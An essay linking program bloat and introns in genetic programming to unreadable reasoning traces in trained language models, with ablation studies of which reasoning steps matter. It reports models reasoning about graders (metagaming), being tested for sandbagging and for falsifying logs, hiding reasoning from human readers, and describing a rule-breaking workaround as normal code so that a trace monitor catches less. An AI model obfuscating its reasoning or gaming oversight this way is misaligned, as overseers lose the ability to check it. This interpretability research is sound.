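# Bloat and introns in genetic programming, and what they suggest about unreadable reasoning traces

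## Evolved programs and trained reasoning: the background

Genetic programming (GP) is a way of getting a computer to write programs by breeding them. It starts with random programs, runs each one to see how well it does some task, and builds new programs out of pieces of the better ones. John Koza popularised the method in the early 1990s, and its users soon noticed that after a while the programs kept getting longer without getting better, and that much of the extra code did nothing.

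People who train language models to reason have since seen something that looks similar. These models write out their working before they answer, and after training that working can contain padding, strange vocabulary and stretches that nobody can follow. Over thirty years, GP researchers have developed explanations for useless code, and some of them may also apply to these reasoning traces. Which ones apply depends on how evolution and training each work.

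### How genetic programming works

A GP program is usually a tree. In the tree for max(x + x, x + 3y), the variables and the constant 3 are the leaves, and the operations (max, plus, times) are the inner nodes. Whoever sets up the run chooses the available variables, constants and operations, and supplies fitness cases, which are inputs paired with the outputs a good program should give. A program's fitness is its score on those cases.

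*A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the standard loop. The algorithm runs and scores every program, then picks parents, most often by tournament, in which the best of a few randomly drawn programs becomes a parent. Only the ranking counts, so a program that scores far above the rest cannot dominate the next generation, and a mediocre one sometimes wins because the others drawn with it are worse. Crossover then picks a random node in each of two parents and replaces the subtree at the first node with a copy of the subtree at the second. Mutation replaces a random part of one parent with a new random piece. The children form the next generation, and the loop repeats until some program is good enough or time runs out.

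A toy example shows one round of this process. The task is symbolic regression, which means searching for a formula that fits some data. The data come from x² + x + 1. The four fitness cases are x = −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their correct outputs are 1, 1, 3 and 7. The score is the total error over the four cases, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

| Generation | Program | Outputs | Error | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
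| 0 | A: (x + 1) + (x − x) | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 0 | B: (x × x) + 1 | 2, 1, 2, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0 | C: 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 0 | D: x | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | Copy of B | 2, 1, 2, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | Mutant of C: x + 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | First child of A and B: (x + ((x × x) + 1)) + (x − x) | 1, 1, 3, 7 | 0 | 11 |
| 1 | Second child of A and B: 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 1 |

D is the worst program and leaves no offspring. B is the best, and the algorithm copies it unchanged. Mutation replaces C's single constant with a randomly grown x + 2. A and B then undergo the version of crossover that produces two children. The randomly chosen cut points are the leaf 1 in A and the root of B, so all of B replaces the 1 in A, and the 1 becomes a program on its own.

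The first child is a perfect solution, but it still contains (x − x). That code survived only because it happened to be in A when crossover cut A at a lucky point, and it could easily have been lost. *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* (Genetic Programming Inc., 2003) works through a run with the same target, in which one of the first four programs is (x + 1) − 0. In that run, the useless subtraction stays in the less fit child, and the perfect program doesn't contain it. With only four programs, whether useless code survives is a matter of luck, but real runs have thousands or millions of programs and make about 90% of them by crossover, so even a small tendency to keep or drop useless code adds up.

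### Bloat and its vocabulary

The piece (x − x) is an intron: code that can be removed without changing the program's output on the cases tested. The perfect child has an absolute length of 11 nodes. Removing (x − x) and the plus sign that joins it to the rest leaves 7 nodes, the child's effective length. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, uses "intron" only for a subtree that cannot affect the output even if crossover alters it, and would count (x − x) as an evolved constant. The broader definition above covers both.

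The gap between the two lengths can become very large. Langdon evolved populations of 500 programs to compute a Boolean function of six inputs, and kept evolving them long after they had solved it. One run lasted 5,355 generations, until a tree reached the limit of a million nodes. The average effective length in that run was 497.

This kind of growth is called bloat, which Poli and colleagues define as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". They warn against treating all growth as bloat, since a run that starts from small random programs may need bigger ones to solve the problem. The perfect child above is larger than either parent, and 7 of its 11 nodes contribute to its result. Bloated programs take more computation to run, are hard to interpret and may do worse on new inputs. The *Field Guide* sets out several theories of what causes bloat and reports that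 none is universally accepted.

The commonest remedy is parsimony pressure, any rule in selection that favours smaller programs. In its classic form it replaces the fitness f(x) of a program x with

f(x) − c × ℓ(x),

where ℓ(x) is the program's size and c is a constant that sets how much size costs. Let fitness in the toy case be minus the error. With c = 0.1 the perfect child scores −1.1, while the same program without its intron would score −0.7 and win. With c = 1 the perfect child scores −11 and loses to x + 2, which is wrong but short and scores −7. A gentler version, which Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019), in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, describe, uses size only to break ties between equally fit programs.

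### Training on outcomes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. Pretraining on a very large body of text first sets these probabilities. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, before its final answer, and further training shifts the probabilities so that right answers come up more often.

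In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the final answer alone. Nobody scores the trace. A common algorithm for this is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, analyse in detail. For each question the model writes a group of responses, a checker gives each response a reward R, and the algorithm computes an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the group's average:

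A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose the question is 17 × 6. The first trace splits it into 60 and 42 and adds them to get 102. The second makes the same split but adds wrongly and answers 92. The third guesses 100. The fourth states that 17 is prime and then gives 102. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

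The training step raises or lowers the log-probability of each response in proportion to its advantage. That log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, so the same advantage multiplies every token's term. (The original form of GRPO also divides by the length of the response, which bears on why traces grow.) The remark about primes gets the same +1 as the multiplication next to it. In the second trace, the correct split into 60 and 42 gets the same −1 as the slip that followed it. Working out which parts of a response earned its score is called credit assignment, and this method does very little of this.

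More samples help, up to a point. If the model remarks on primes as often in its wrong traces as in its right ones, the updates that make the remark more likely and those that make it less likely cancel on average. But training strengthens whatever tends to accompany a right answer, whether or not it contributed. "Vestigial reasoning" is one name for the useless part of what gets strengthened. When all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

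### Where the two processes match

GP also gives one score to a whole program, so the score covers (x − x) just as the reward for a reasoning trace covers the remark about primes. This is the strongest similarity between GP and trained reasoning.

| Genetic programming | Trained reasoning | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Reasoning trace plus answer | Fair: a program has fixed rules for running, while each token of a trace can influence what the model writes next |
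| Population | The model's distribution over traces | Fair: a stored list against probabilities held in one set of weights |
| Fitness on the test cases | Reward for the final answer | Close |
| Selection of parents | Policy update, the change to the model's probabilities | Close in simplified models |
| Mutation | Randomness in sampling | Loose: the model samples from what it already finds likely |
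| Crossover | None | No direct match |
| Random first population | Pretrained model | Poor |

The most serious gap in the analogy is that training has no crossover: nothing in the training loop cuts a passage out of one trace and pastes it into another. Several of the explanations for bloat rely on the damage that crossover does, or on the sizes of the pieces it moves, and those apply to traces only if something else in training has the same effect. Training can also spread material in a way that GP can't, because all of a model's traces come from the same weights. An update on an algebra question can therefore change how the model writes about geometry.

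The pretrained language matters nearly as much. GP normally begins with random trees (though users can seed the first population with promising ones), whereas a language model has already learned from a large body of human writing when reinforcement learning begins. One example is the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models which hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 runs. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. In the open model OLMo-3, the word appeared during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining whose data included reasoning traces.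 Reinforcement learning then raised its frequency from about 5 to about 13 uses per thousand tokens. An oddity in a trained trace may therefore have existed before reinforcement learning and only become more frequent during it, so attributing it to the reward requires checking what the model wrote beforehand.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a related limit from theory. They sort a model's possible responses into kinds and derive how the share of each kind changes under GRPO. The result resembles the replicator equation, a standard description of natural selection:

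dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (fᵢ − f̄),

where pᵢ is the share of kind i, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ the average fitness. Kinds that do better than average spread. But a kind with a share of exactly zero stays at zero, because the model never samples it and there is nothing to reinforce. Mutation in GP has no such barrier. The one exception among Kou and colleagues' 18 runs does not break the rule either: its starting model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, which is very rare and still more than zero.

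### Who has made the comparison

Rad and colleagues say explicitly that GRPO is like natural selection. They tested their model's prediction that accuracy should rise as long as the checker passes right answers more often than wrong ones, and fall once that reverses. When they corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, accuracy switched from rising to falling at about that point.

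The mathematical link is older than reasoning models. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) credits earlier work in game theory with formally connecting the replicator equation to this family of training methods. According to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), natural gradient updates give the replicator equation exactly, while ordinary gradient updates give a "warped" version of it. The warping could matter for readability. Under the exact equation, two equally successful kinds of response keep their relative shares. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, whichever was more common at the start eventually takes over completely. If that holds in real training, and a readable style and an unreadable one earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common will replace the other.

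Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, make the most explicit comparison. They treat each pair of a prompt and a response as a member of a population, and derive for it the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of some trait changes from one generation to the next:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

Here s is the amount of the trait in a response, say the number of filler words, and T is its average. The weight ω is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The second term is zero for any trait that can be read off the text, since a given text has the same number of filler words whichever version of the model wrote it. The average number of filler words then rises exactly when the update shifts probability towards responses that have more of them. In 20 steps of GRPO on school arithmetic problems,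 with the internal features under study held fixed to make the second term zero, the equation's estimate of each change correlated at 0.98 with the measured change.

That figure is impressive, but it cannot show that traces fill up for the same reasons programs do. The Price equation follows from the definitions and holds for any process that reweights a population, so a good fit shows that the sampling was sound. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting mechanism, which attributes changes after they happen but does not forecast them. They note that Altenberg applied it to genetic algorithms in 1995, and that Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it as a common framework for many learning algorithms. Because the equation fits all of these, a good fit does little to distinguish between them.

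Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls human evolution a bad analogy for AI training, partly because most of what each generation of animals learns is lost when it dies. His objection mostly doesn't apply to the comparison between GP and trained reasoning, because he was arguing about sudden jumps in capability and GP programs have no lifetime learning to lose. It is still a fair example of how an analogy can fail because of an overlooked detail.

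The discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows the trouble with using evolutionary terms loosely. Commenters borrow "spandrel", a biologist's term for a by-product with no function of its own, for the strange repeated words in the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3, and "drift" for slow changes in what the model's words mean. They disagree about whether the cause is outcome training, a poor starting point or later safety training. One commenter objects that he cannot tell which observations the rival view would rule out.

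An explanation borrowed from GP ought to meet that objection. One such explanation is hitchhiking, in which useless material spreads because it sits beside useful material. If hitchhiking accounts for a piece of filler, researchers should be able to confirm that deleting the filler leaves the model's answers unchanged, and that the filler appeared more often in rewarded traces than in the rest while it was spreading.

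## What unreadable reasoning traces look like

To test whether filler hitchhikes on useful reasoning, we need examples of filler, and the odd material in reasoning traces comes in several types. Some traces repeat the same strange word a dozen times. Others use ordinary words in unusual senses, switch language in mid-sentence, or consist of notes with most of the grammar missing. These types may well have different causes, so an explanation from genetic programming that fits one can fail for another.

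### Repeated words and runs of dots

The best-known examples come from OpenAI's o3. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a study of scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend) that included excerpts from o3's traces. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes several of them. One contains the string "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. In another, o3 has to state whether it underperformed on purpose. The trace repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" until o3 writes that it is going insane and should step back, and then returns to the question in ordinary sentences.

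The study also compared o3's word counts with ordinary web text. According to 1a3orn, "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's traces on science questions as in normal human writing, and 6,943 times as common in its traces on alignment tests. A forum commenter who read the same study puts the highest ratio for "overshadow" at about 60,000. These ratios are so large partly because the words are rare in ordinary text. If a word appears once in a million words of web text, a ratio of 8,344 means about 8 uses per thousand words of reasoning, which is still high for a cooking term in reasoning about science.

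The word counts matter because excerpts alone could mislead. 1a3orn at first suspected that the published oddities were rare cases, perhaps one in a thousand, but withdrew that guess when other commenters pointed to the counts. The excerpts could still mislead because they mostly come from tests in which the model is working out what its examiners want. In a school arithmetic problem, a stray "overshadow" would look like plain filler.

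In tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's later model GPT-5 produced long runs of dots. StanislavKrym, a commenter under 1a3orn's post, noticed that nearly every block of dots in METR's excerpts was 16 long. This is evidence against the idea that the model used dots to keep count of something, since that would presumably take different numbers of dots. However, METR had cut some of the dots for brevity.

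The loops and the dots are the parts of these traces that look most like introns. But the fact that they look useless is only weak evidence that they are, until somebody tests it by removing them.

### Ordinary words with new meanings

In March 2026 OpenAI published a post on what it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. OpenAI tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from part of o3's reinforcement learning on five scenarios. This part of the training aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. One scenario tests whether the model falsifies readings it has to log when they exceed a required limit.

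Early checkpoints rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later ones used them more often, and a growing share of those uses referred to something outside the story that might be judging the model. OpenAI charts both changes but doesn't give the rates as numbers.

Some of this increase can be explained without any drift in meaning, because a model that writes more about graders will use more words for them. During the same period of training, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The choice of words is still odd, since "scoreboard" and "aggregator" aren't normal names for a grader. A reader who takes them in their usual sense will miss what the trace is about.

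Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming either. In the log scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the traces stayed about the same length. This kind of drift is therefore a different problem from bloat, since a trace can become harder to read without any extra material.

Shifted words are also much harder to find than "disclaim" or "illusions", and OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to spot them. One of the stranger cases is "Redwood". METR had noticed GPT-5 attributing tests to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had nothing to do with them. In the five scenarios, the model OpenAI studied wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and seemed to use it for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. One commenter reads the highest rate on OpenAI's chart as 0.35 uses per thousand tokens.

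1a3orn regards this as new jargon, far from a new language. Bronson Schoen, who worked on both the scheming study and the metagaming post, replies that nobody is claiming it is a new language, and that shifted meanings are enough of a problem by themselves. He finds that o3's traces depend so heavily on the model's own vocabulary that a reader can explain the same action in several incompatible ways.

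### Mixed languages and shorthand

The best figures on mixed languages are in OpenAI's system card (a developer's report on a model's safety and abilities) for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, published in February 2026. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, more than thirty times the rate for GPT-5 (0.016%) or a version of GPT-5.2 (0.012%). The foreign words often made sense in context as substitutes for English ones, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into loops. This measure misses foreign words written in the Latin alphabet, such as German or Spanish ones.

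Like OpenAI's models, DeepSeek's R1 mixed languages, often enough that its developers added a reward for keeping to one. 1a3orn has since found a clue to where the Chinese in such traces may come from. In one trace, a Chinese phrase contains a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a common mistake when people type Chinese phonetically on an English keyboard. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from text that people typed in a hurry. This fits what Kou and colleagues found about "wait".

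1a3orn makes the same argument about shorthand, using DeepSeek V3.2 and invented puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The traces begin in more or less complete sentences. Later they drop verbs, use forms of "to be" less often, and leave out the spaces after commas. People working something out on paper write in much the same way, so this shorthand need not be an early stage of a private code.

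Recent OpenAI models write clipped notes as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) prints the traces of three models on one physics question, each told to alternate capital and lowercase letters while reasoning. GPT-5.5 starts with "We need answer multiple choice" and spends much of the trace on whether to obey the instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol writes even less and finishes with a bare formula. GPT-6 Astra sets out an orderly calculation, in alternating capitals throughout. Because the instruction is so odd, these traces are weak evidence of how the models normally write, though the missing words in the first two match the style of earlier OpenAI excerpts.

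Astra's traces also often contain very little. OpenAI reports that they are shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and that a model that checks them for misbehaviour catches less of it as a result. In some coding tests, Astra described a workaround that broke the rules as if it were a normal way to organise code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way round the constraint. When a user told Astra to think about anything except the question, it answered correctly after a trace that was readable English but entirely filler, describing sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug.

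### Is drift the default?

Schoen argues that outcome-based reinforcement learning produces drift unless developers prevent it. Nothing in such training keeps the words of the trace to their usual meanings. If a laboratory's models write readable traces, he suspects that the laboratory trained them to, either directly or by starting each new model on traces from an older model that was trained to write readably.

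Nostalgebrist, another pseudonymous writer, thinks the strangeness is mostly confined to OpenAI's models, especially o3. Several models from other laboratories are more capable than o3, or probably had far more reinforcement learning, yet they write in much more ordinary English. On this view, what matters is how a model reasons when reinforcement learning begins, because one that starts out readable tends to stay readable. 1a3orn largely agrees, and suspects that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models on traces from o3. If so, the later models inherited their oddities from o3, and those oddities are not independent evidence of drift.

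Kou and colleagues' results on "wait" support the idea that the starting point matters, but they are less relevant to how words change meaning. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" were in o3's vocabulary all along, and a new sense of an old word can spread through small changes in how a model uses it.

Both sides cite DeepSeek's models. The company first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without examples of readable reasoning, found its traces hard to read, and then used such examples in training R1. Schoen treats R1-Zero's traces as the natural result of reinforcement learning and R1's as the result of a countermeasure. Nostalgebrist replies with figures from a study by the researcher Jozdien, which scored R1-Zero at 4.59 for illegibility and R1 at 4.30. If those scores are right, the countermeasure made little difference. There is some reason to doubt them, since nostalgebrist finds R1's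 traces perfectly readable in normal use and 1a3orn read hundreds of traces from open models without finding similar illegibility. But if the scores are wrong, Schoen loses one of his few pieces of evidence from outside OpenAI. He would still have Meta's report that its code model could come to write more gibberish when some gibberish traces succeeded.

The commenter Nostalgebrist could not tell which observations Schoen's view would rule out. Schoen can count unreadable traces as evidence of drift and attribute readable ones to training that the laboratory never disclosed. Schoen similarly complains that people who blame each unreadable model on a flaw in its training have to guess at a secret procedure every time, and that none of them predicted the non-Latin words in GPT-5.3-Codex. I think both complaints are fair.

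Schoen reports that o3's repetitive loops come almost entirely from safety training, which followed capability training and included fine-tuning on the traces. Before safety training, the traces had far fewer loops but still didn't read like normal English. The excerpts in OpenAI's metagaming post fit this account. They come from a late checkpoint before safety training and already contain phrases such as "makes illusions" and "vantage of conversation", but none of them repeats a word over and over.

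The odd vocabulary therefore came before the loops, and an explanation based on rewarding answers alone can apply only to the vocabulary. The finding also complicates Schoen's wider argument. Training on the traces made o3's less readable, so we can't assume that Claude's are readable because of whatever training they received. Nostalgebrist makes this point about Anthropic, which accidentally showed graders the traces of several models during part of the models' reinforcement learning.

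### Illegible traces from Anthropic

When 1a3orn's post appeared in October 2025, Jozdien commented that R1 and Grok 4 also wrote strange traces and that only Anthropic's models seemed not to. Nostalgebrist later wrote that it would be surprising if Claude ever became as illegible as o3.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, describes the model's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It reports much jargon and telegraphic writing and, on rare occasions, passages that are almost completely illegible. In one example, a Chinese word for "prove" appears in the middle of an English sentence. Anthropic also had an AI investigator run about 2,900 test sessions with each model, and another Claude model scored the transcripts. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher for illegible thinking than the three earlier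 Claude models in the comparison.

The worst cases came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic used other Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts, and found unreadable reasoning in a few environments when the model worked for a long time. The text filled with invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis, and usually became normal again just before the model used a tool or replied to a person. Anthropic's extreme example is a card puzzle from near the end of training. In that environment, most long traces began readably and gradually became incomprehensible.

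The printed passage consists mostly of card symbols, arrows and hyphens, with rows of skulls, a German swear word and a long scream in capitals. It is unreadable in a different way from o3's "illusions", because most of the symbols seem to refer to something in the puzzle. For example, "K♣→t2" presumably moves the king of clubs to the second column, and the skulls appear where a line of play fails. A patient reader who knew the puzzle could probably reconstruct a good part of the search. Deleting the moves would probably harm the reasoning, though deleting the skulls might not.

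This makes it unlikely that unreadable traces are peculiar to OpenAI, but it doesn't show that they are the default, since Anthropic found the problem in only a few environments and at its worst in one. The heavy notation also suggests compression more than words losing their usual meanings. A better test would train two copies of the same model, with pressure for readability on only one, and check what the words refer to at each checkpoint. Until someone publishes such a test for a large model, the evidence favours the view that the starting text supplies most of the odd material and long reinforcement learning can make it much more common and much denser.

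### Six candidate causes

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange traces, which can operate together, and suggests how to tell them apart.

| Candidate cause | What would be happening | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| New, better language | The model finds terms that suit its tasks better than ordinary English | Removing them hurts performance a great deal |
| Spandrels | Useless words happened to occur in successful traces, and training reinforced them | Removing them does little or no harm |
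| Context refresh | A stretch of nonsense helps the model out of a repetitive line of thought | The nonsense comes in large chunks, and removing it does some harm |
| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its reasoning from human readers | Odd words are more common when people are likely to be checking |
| Natural drift | Language wanders during training, with no benefit to the model | Penalising odd language costs nothing |
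| Conflicting shards | Two learned habits interfere with each other | Odd language appears on unusual questions and doesn't grow much over training |

"Marinade" was more common on science questions than on alignment tests, the opposite of what deliberate obfuscation would produce, and 1a3orn sees no mechanism that would produce obfuscation unless developers train on the content of the traces. Natural drift may not be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered R1's performance. A commenter adds that common training algorithms penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which should slow random drift. The card puzzle may be an example of the first cause on the list, although its notation looks like something a person might scribble.

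Spandrels most closely resemble introns that spread by hitchhiking, and o3's loops seem to be the obvious example. Jozdien suspects that even the words in these loops may be slightly useful, because each additional token gives the model another round of computation. If so, removing them would slightly lower accuracy. But accuracy would also fall because the model is not used to traces without these words, and the two effects are hard to separate.

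One cause can also turn into another. 1a3orn imagines a repeated word that starts as a spandrel, is then reinforced because it happens to break up stale reasoning, and later acquires a use. Deleting the word from the finished model's reasoning traces would show its current effect, but finding out how it got there would require earlier checkpoints.

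## Testing which parts do nothing

Researchers in GP have long tested whether a piece of a program does anything by deleting it and checking whether the result changes. In 1995, Nordin and Banzhaf used this test in *Complexity Compression and Evolution* to measure how much of an evolved program affects its output. Researchers now run similar tests on reasoning traces and find that most steps can be removed without changing the answer. That finding is less certain than it seems, because a trace behaves differently from a program when part of it is missing.

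### The no-operation test

Nordin and Banzhaf's programs were lists of instructions rather than trees. Each instruction added, subtracted or multiplied numbers held in registers, which are named storage slots, and the task was to reproduce a polynomial from ten fitness cases. To find the introns, they replaced one instruction at a time with a no-operation (an instruction that has no effect) and reran the program. If the output stayed the same on all ten cases, they counted the instruction as an intron and left it out of the effective length.

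The toy program below squares its input. The input is in register a, the output is in register b, and b starts at 0.

| Instruction | Output with a no-operation in its place | Counted as | Can it really go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = a × a | a² | Intron | Only if the other copy stays |
| b = a × a | a² | Intron | Only if the other copy stays |
| c = a + 3 | a² | Intron | Yes |
| b = b + 1 | a² − 1 | Active | Yes, together with the next line |
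| b = b − 1 | a² + 1 | Active | Yes, together with the line above |

The test correctly identifies c = a + 3 as an intron, because no other line uses c. It also wrongly flags both copies of b = a × a, because removing either one leaves the other to compute the same value. It misses the last two lines, which cancel and could both be removed, because removing either one alone changes the output. Deleting all three supposed introns would leave a program that adds 1 and subtracts 1 without squaring a.

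Nordin and Banzhaf knew that their test misses cancelling pairs, and give the example of a = a + 1 followed by a = a − 1. They argue that these pairs hardly affect the measurement, because crossover easily breaks them and single-instruction introns soon replace them. They don't discuss duplicates. Missed pairs make their figure for the effective length too high and duplicates make it too low, so it isn't the lower bound they say it is.

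They applied the test to a population of 2,000 programs over 40 generations. Until about generation 7, fitness improved quickly and the lengths changed little. The effective length then fell. Finally, the absolute length began to grow exponentially while the effective length stayed small, and in longer runs this growth continued without limit. The programs were short, averaging under 700 bits, or about 22 instructions. The effective length shows that better programs didn't need more code, though somebody looking only at total size might have concluded that they did, because fitness was still improving while the absolute length grew rapidly.

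### Kinds of intron

Some introns are useless only as long as nobody touches them. In (x − x), crossover could replace the second x with 3y, and the result, x − 3y, would usually change the program's output. Code is inoperative if it has no effect as it stands. It is inviable if nothing put in its place could have an effect either. Nordin and Banzhaf call inviable code an "absolute intron", and their example is a branch that never runs:

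if 2 < 1 then {anything at all} else {useful code}

The no-operation test detects both kinds but can't distinguish them, because it uses only one replacement. The difference matters in GP because crossover inside an inviable block can't harm the program.

Whether code is an intron can also depend on the test cases. A global intron does nothing on any valid input, while a local intron does nothing on the fitness cases but may do something elsewhere. Suppose the cases ask for the squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Nordin and Banzhaf give this program, which gets all four right:

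(IF (< X 4) (X*X) (+ 0 0))

The program returns x² when x is below 4 and 0 otherwise, so it fails when x is 4 or more. The condition and the zero are local introns, and deleting them would improve the program. But other local introns can be useful. A line that makes negative inputs positive does nothing if every test input is positive, but without it the program may fail when it receives a negative number.

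### Deleting and cutting text

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, ran the closest equivalent of the no-operation test on traces. They tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, on problems from the standard sets GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). They split each correct trace into steps at paragraph breaks and at words such as "so" and "wait", deleted one step at a time, and checked whether the answer was still right. Deletion changed the answer for 80 of 8,507 steps (0.9%) on MATH-500 and 125 of 3,042 (4.1%) on GSM8K. In DeepSeek-R1's arithmetic traces, none of the 698 steps was necessary by this measure.

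When researchers replace an instruction with a no-operation, the rest of the program runs again without it, but when they delete a sentence from a trace, the later sentences stay unchanged, including any results the model worked out with the help of the deleted one. For example, if a trace reads "17 × 6 is 60 + 42, and 60 + 42 is 102", deleting the first half leaves the answer in the trace. Deletion may therefore overstate the share of steps in the competition traces that are introns, which is about 99% at face value.

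Zhai and colleagues' own results show how easily this can happen. They gave a judge model small parts of the traces and asked it for the answer. The last 5% of a trace from the model QwQ-32B was always enough, so deleting a step from the middle could hardly make a difference, whatever the step did when QwQ-32B wrote it.

Cutting off the end of the trace avoids this problem. Zhai and colleagues kept only the first k steps, forced the model to answer, and looked for the smallest k that gave the right answer, which they call k*. For a trace of N steps, the redundancy is

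ρ = 1 − k*/N.

Average redundancy ranged from 61.3% to 92.5% across the models and problem sets. In one 86-step trace about the domain of log x², the model had the answer after the first step and used the other 85 to derive it again, consider whether "log" meant the natural logarithm, and try other readings of the formula. At the other extreme, every step was necessary in a 45-step trace on converting a number to another base.

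In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces. This is hard to interpret because the cuts always left at least one step, and Zhai and colleagues did not check which problems the models could solve with no reasoning. If a model can answer a question immediately, its whole trace may be unnecessary, and the redundancy then reflects how easy the question is for the model more than how the trace is written.

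They also had a non-reasoning model, GPT-4o-mini, answer from the same shortened traces. On MATH-500, the redundancy of Qwen3-30B-Thinking's traces then fell from 90.9% to 31.0%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is better at extracting answers from text in its own style. It may also be that Qwen3 could solve many of these problems from the question alone and GPT-4o-mini could not.

Even when a trace is redundant, it is hard to tell from the text where it could stop. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's traces as soon as two consecutive steps ended on the same number. This removed 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often repeats an intermediate result before doing the final calculation.

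### Removing steps together

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, dealt with several of these problems. They tested five models on MATH-500 and on HARP, a larger set of competition problems. They kept only questions that a model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without reasoning. They removed every sentence that revealed the answer by itself, and ignored everything after the point where the model had enough to answer.

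They then removed the remaining sentences one at a time, without restoring those already removed. A removal stood only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. This handles duplicates properly because the first copy can go, but the second then has to stay. What remained, which they call the core, averaged between 18% and 31% of the sentences, depending on the model and the problem set.

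That is far from 0.9%. The figures aren't directly comparable, since Nikankin and colleagues used different models and shorter steps, and measured the core against only part of the trace. Still, we'd expect a gap like this if many steps have a substitute elsewhere in the trace. A trace may also have more than one possible core, just as either copy of b = a × a would do, so a sentence outside the core is not necessarily filler.

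The order in which sentences are removed affects how small the core gets. Nikankin and colleagues compared three orders. The best was based on gradients, which measure how strongly each sentence influenced the probability of later ones, and it gave a smaller core than a random order in nine of ten comparisons. The worst came from having Gemini 2.5 Pro read the trace and rank the sentences by importance. It left cores of 31% to 43% of the sentences, compared with 22% to 33% for the random order.

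A capable model that read the whole argument did worse than chance at identifying what could be removed. When it sorted individual sentences into important and removable, its accuracy was at most 60%, compared with 50% for chance. A small classifier that used the reasoning model's internal activations scored about 80% or more, though the labels came from the gradient method, which may have favoured the classifier. If these results hold beyond mathematics, we can't rely on a reader's impression that a passage is or isn't padding.

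### Causal and decorative steps

Instead of deleting steps, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made small changes to the numbers in them. If the model's answer depends on a step, then a wrong number in that step should make the original answer less likely. They measured this effect twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered as well. Their True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

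score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|).

Suppose a trace calculates a total of 102 and then checks it. Altering the check might lower the probability of 102 from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.50 to 0.10 when they are corrupted. The effects are 0.02 and 0.40, so the score, which is their average, is 0.21. A plain deletion test would have measured an effect of only about 0.02, making the check look useless.

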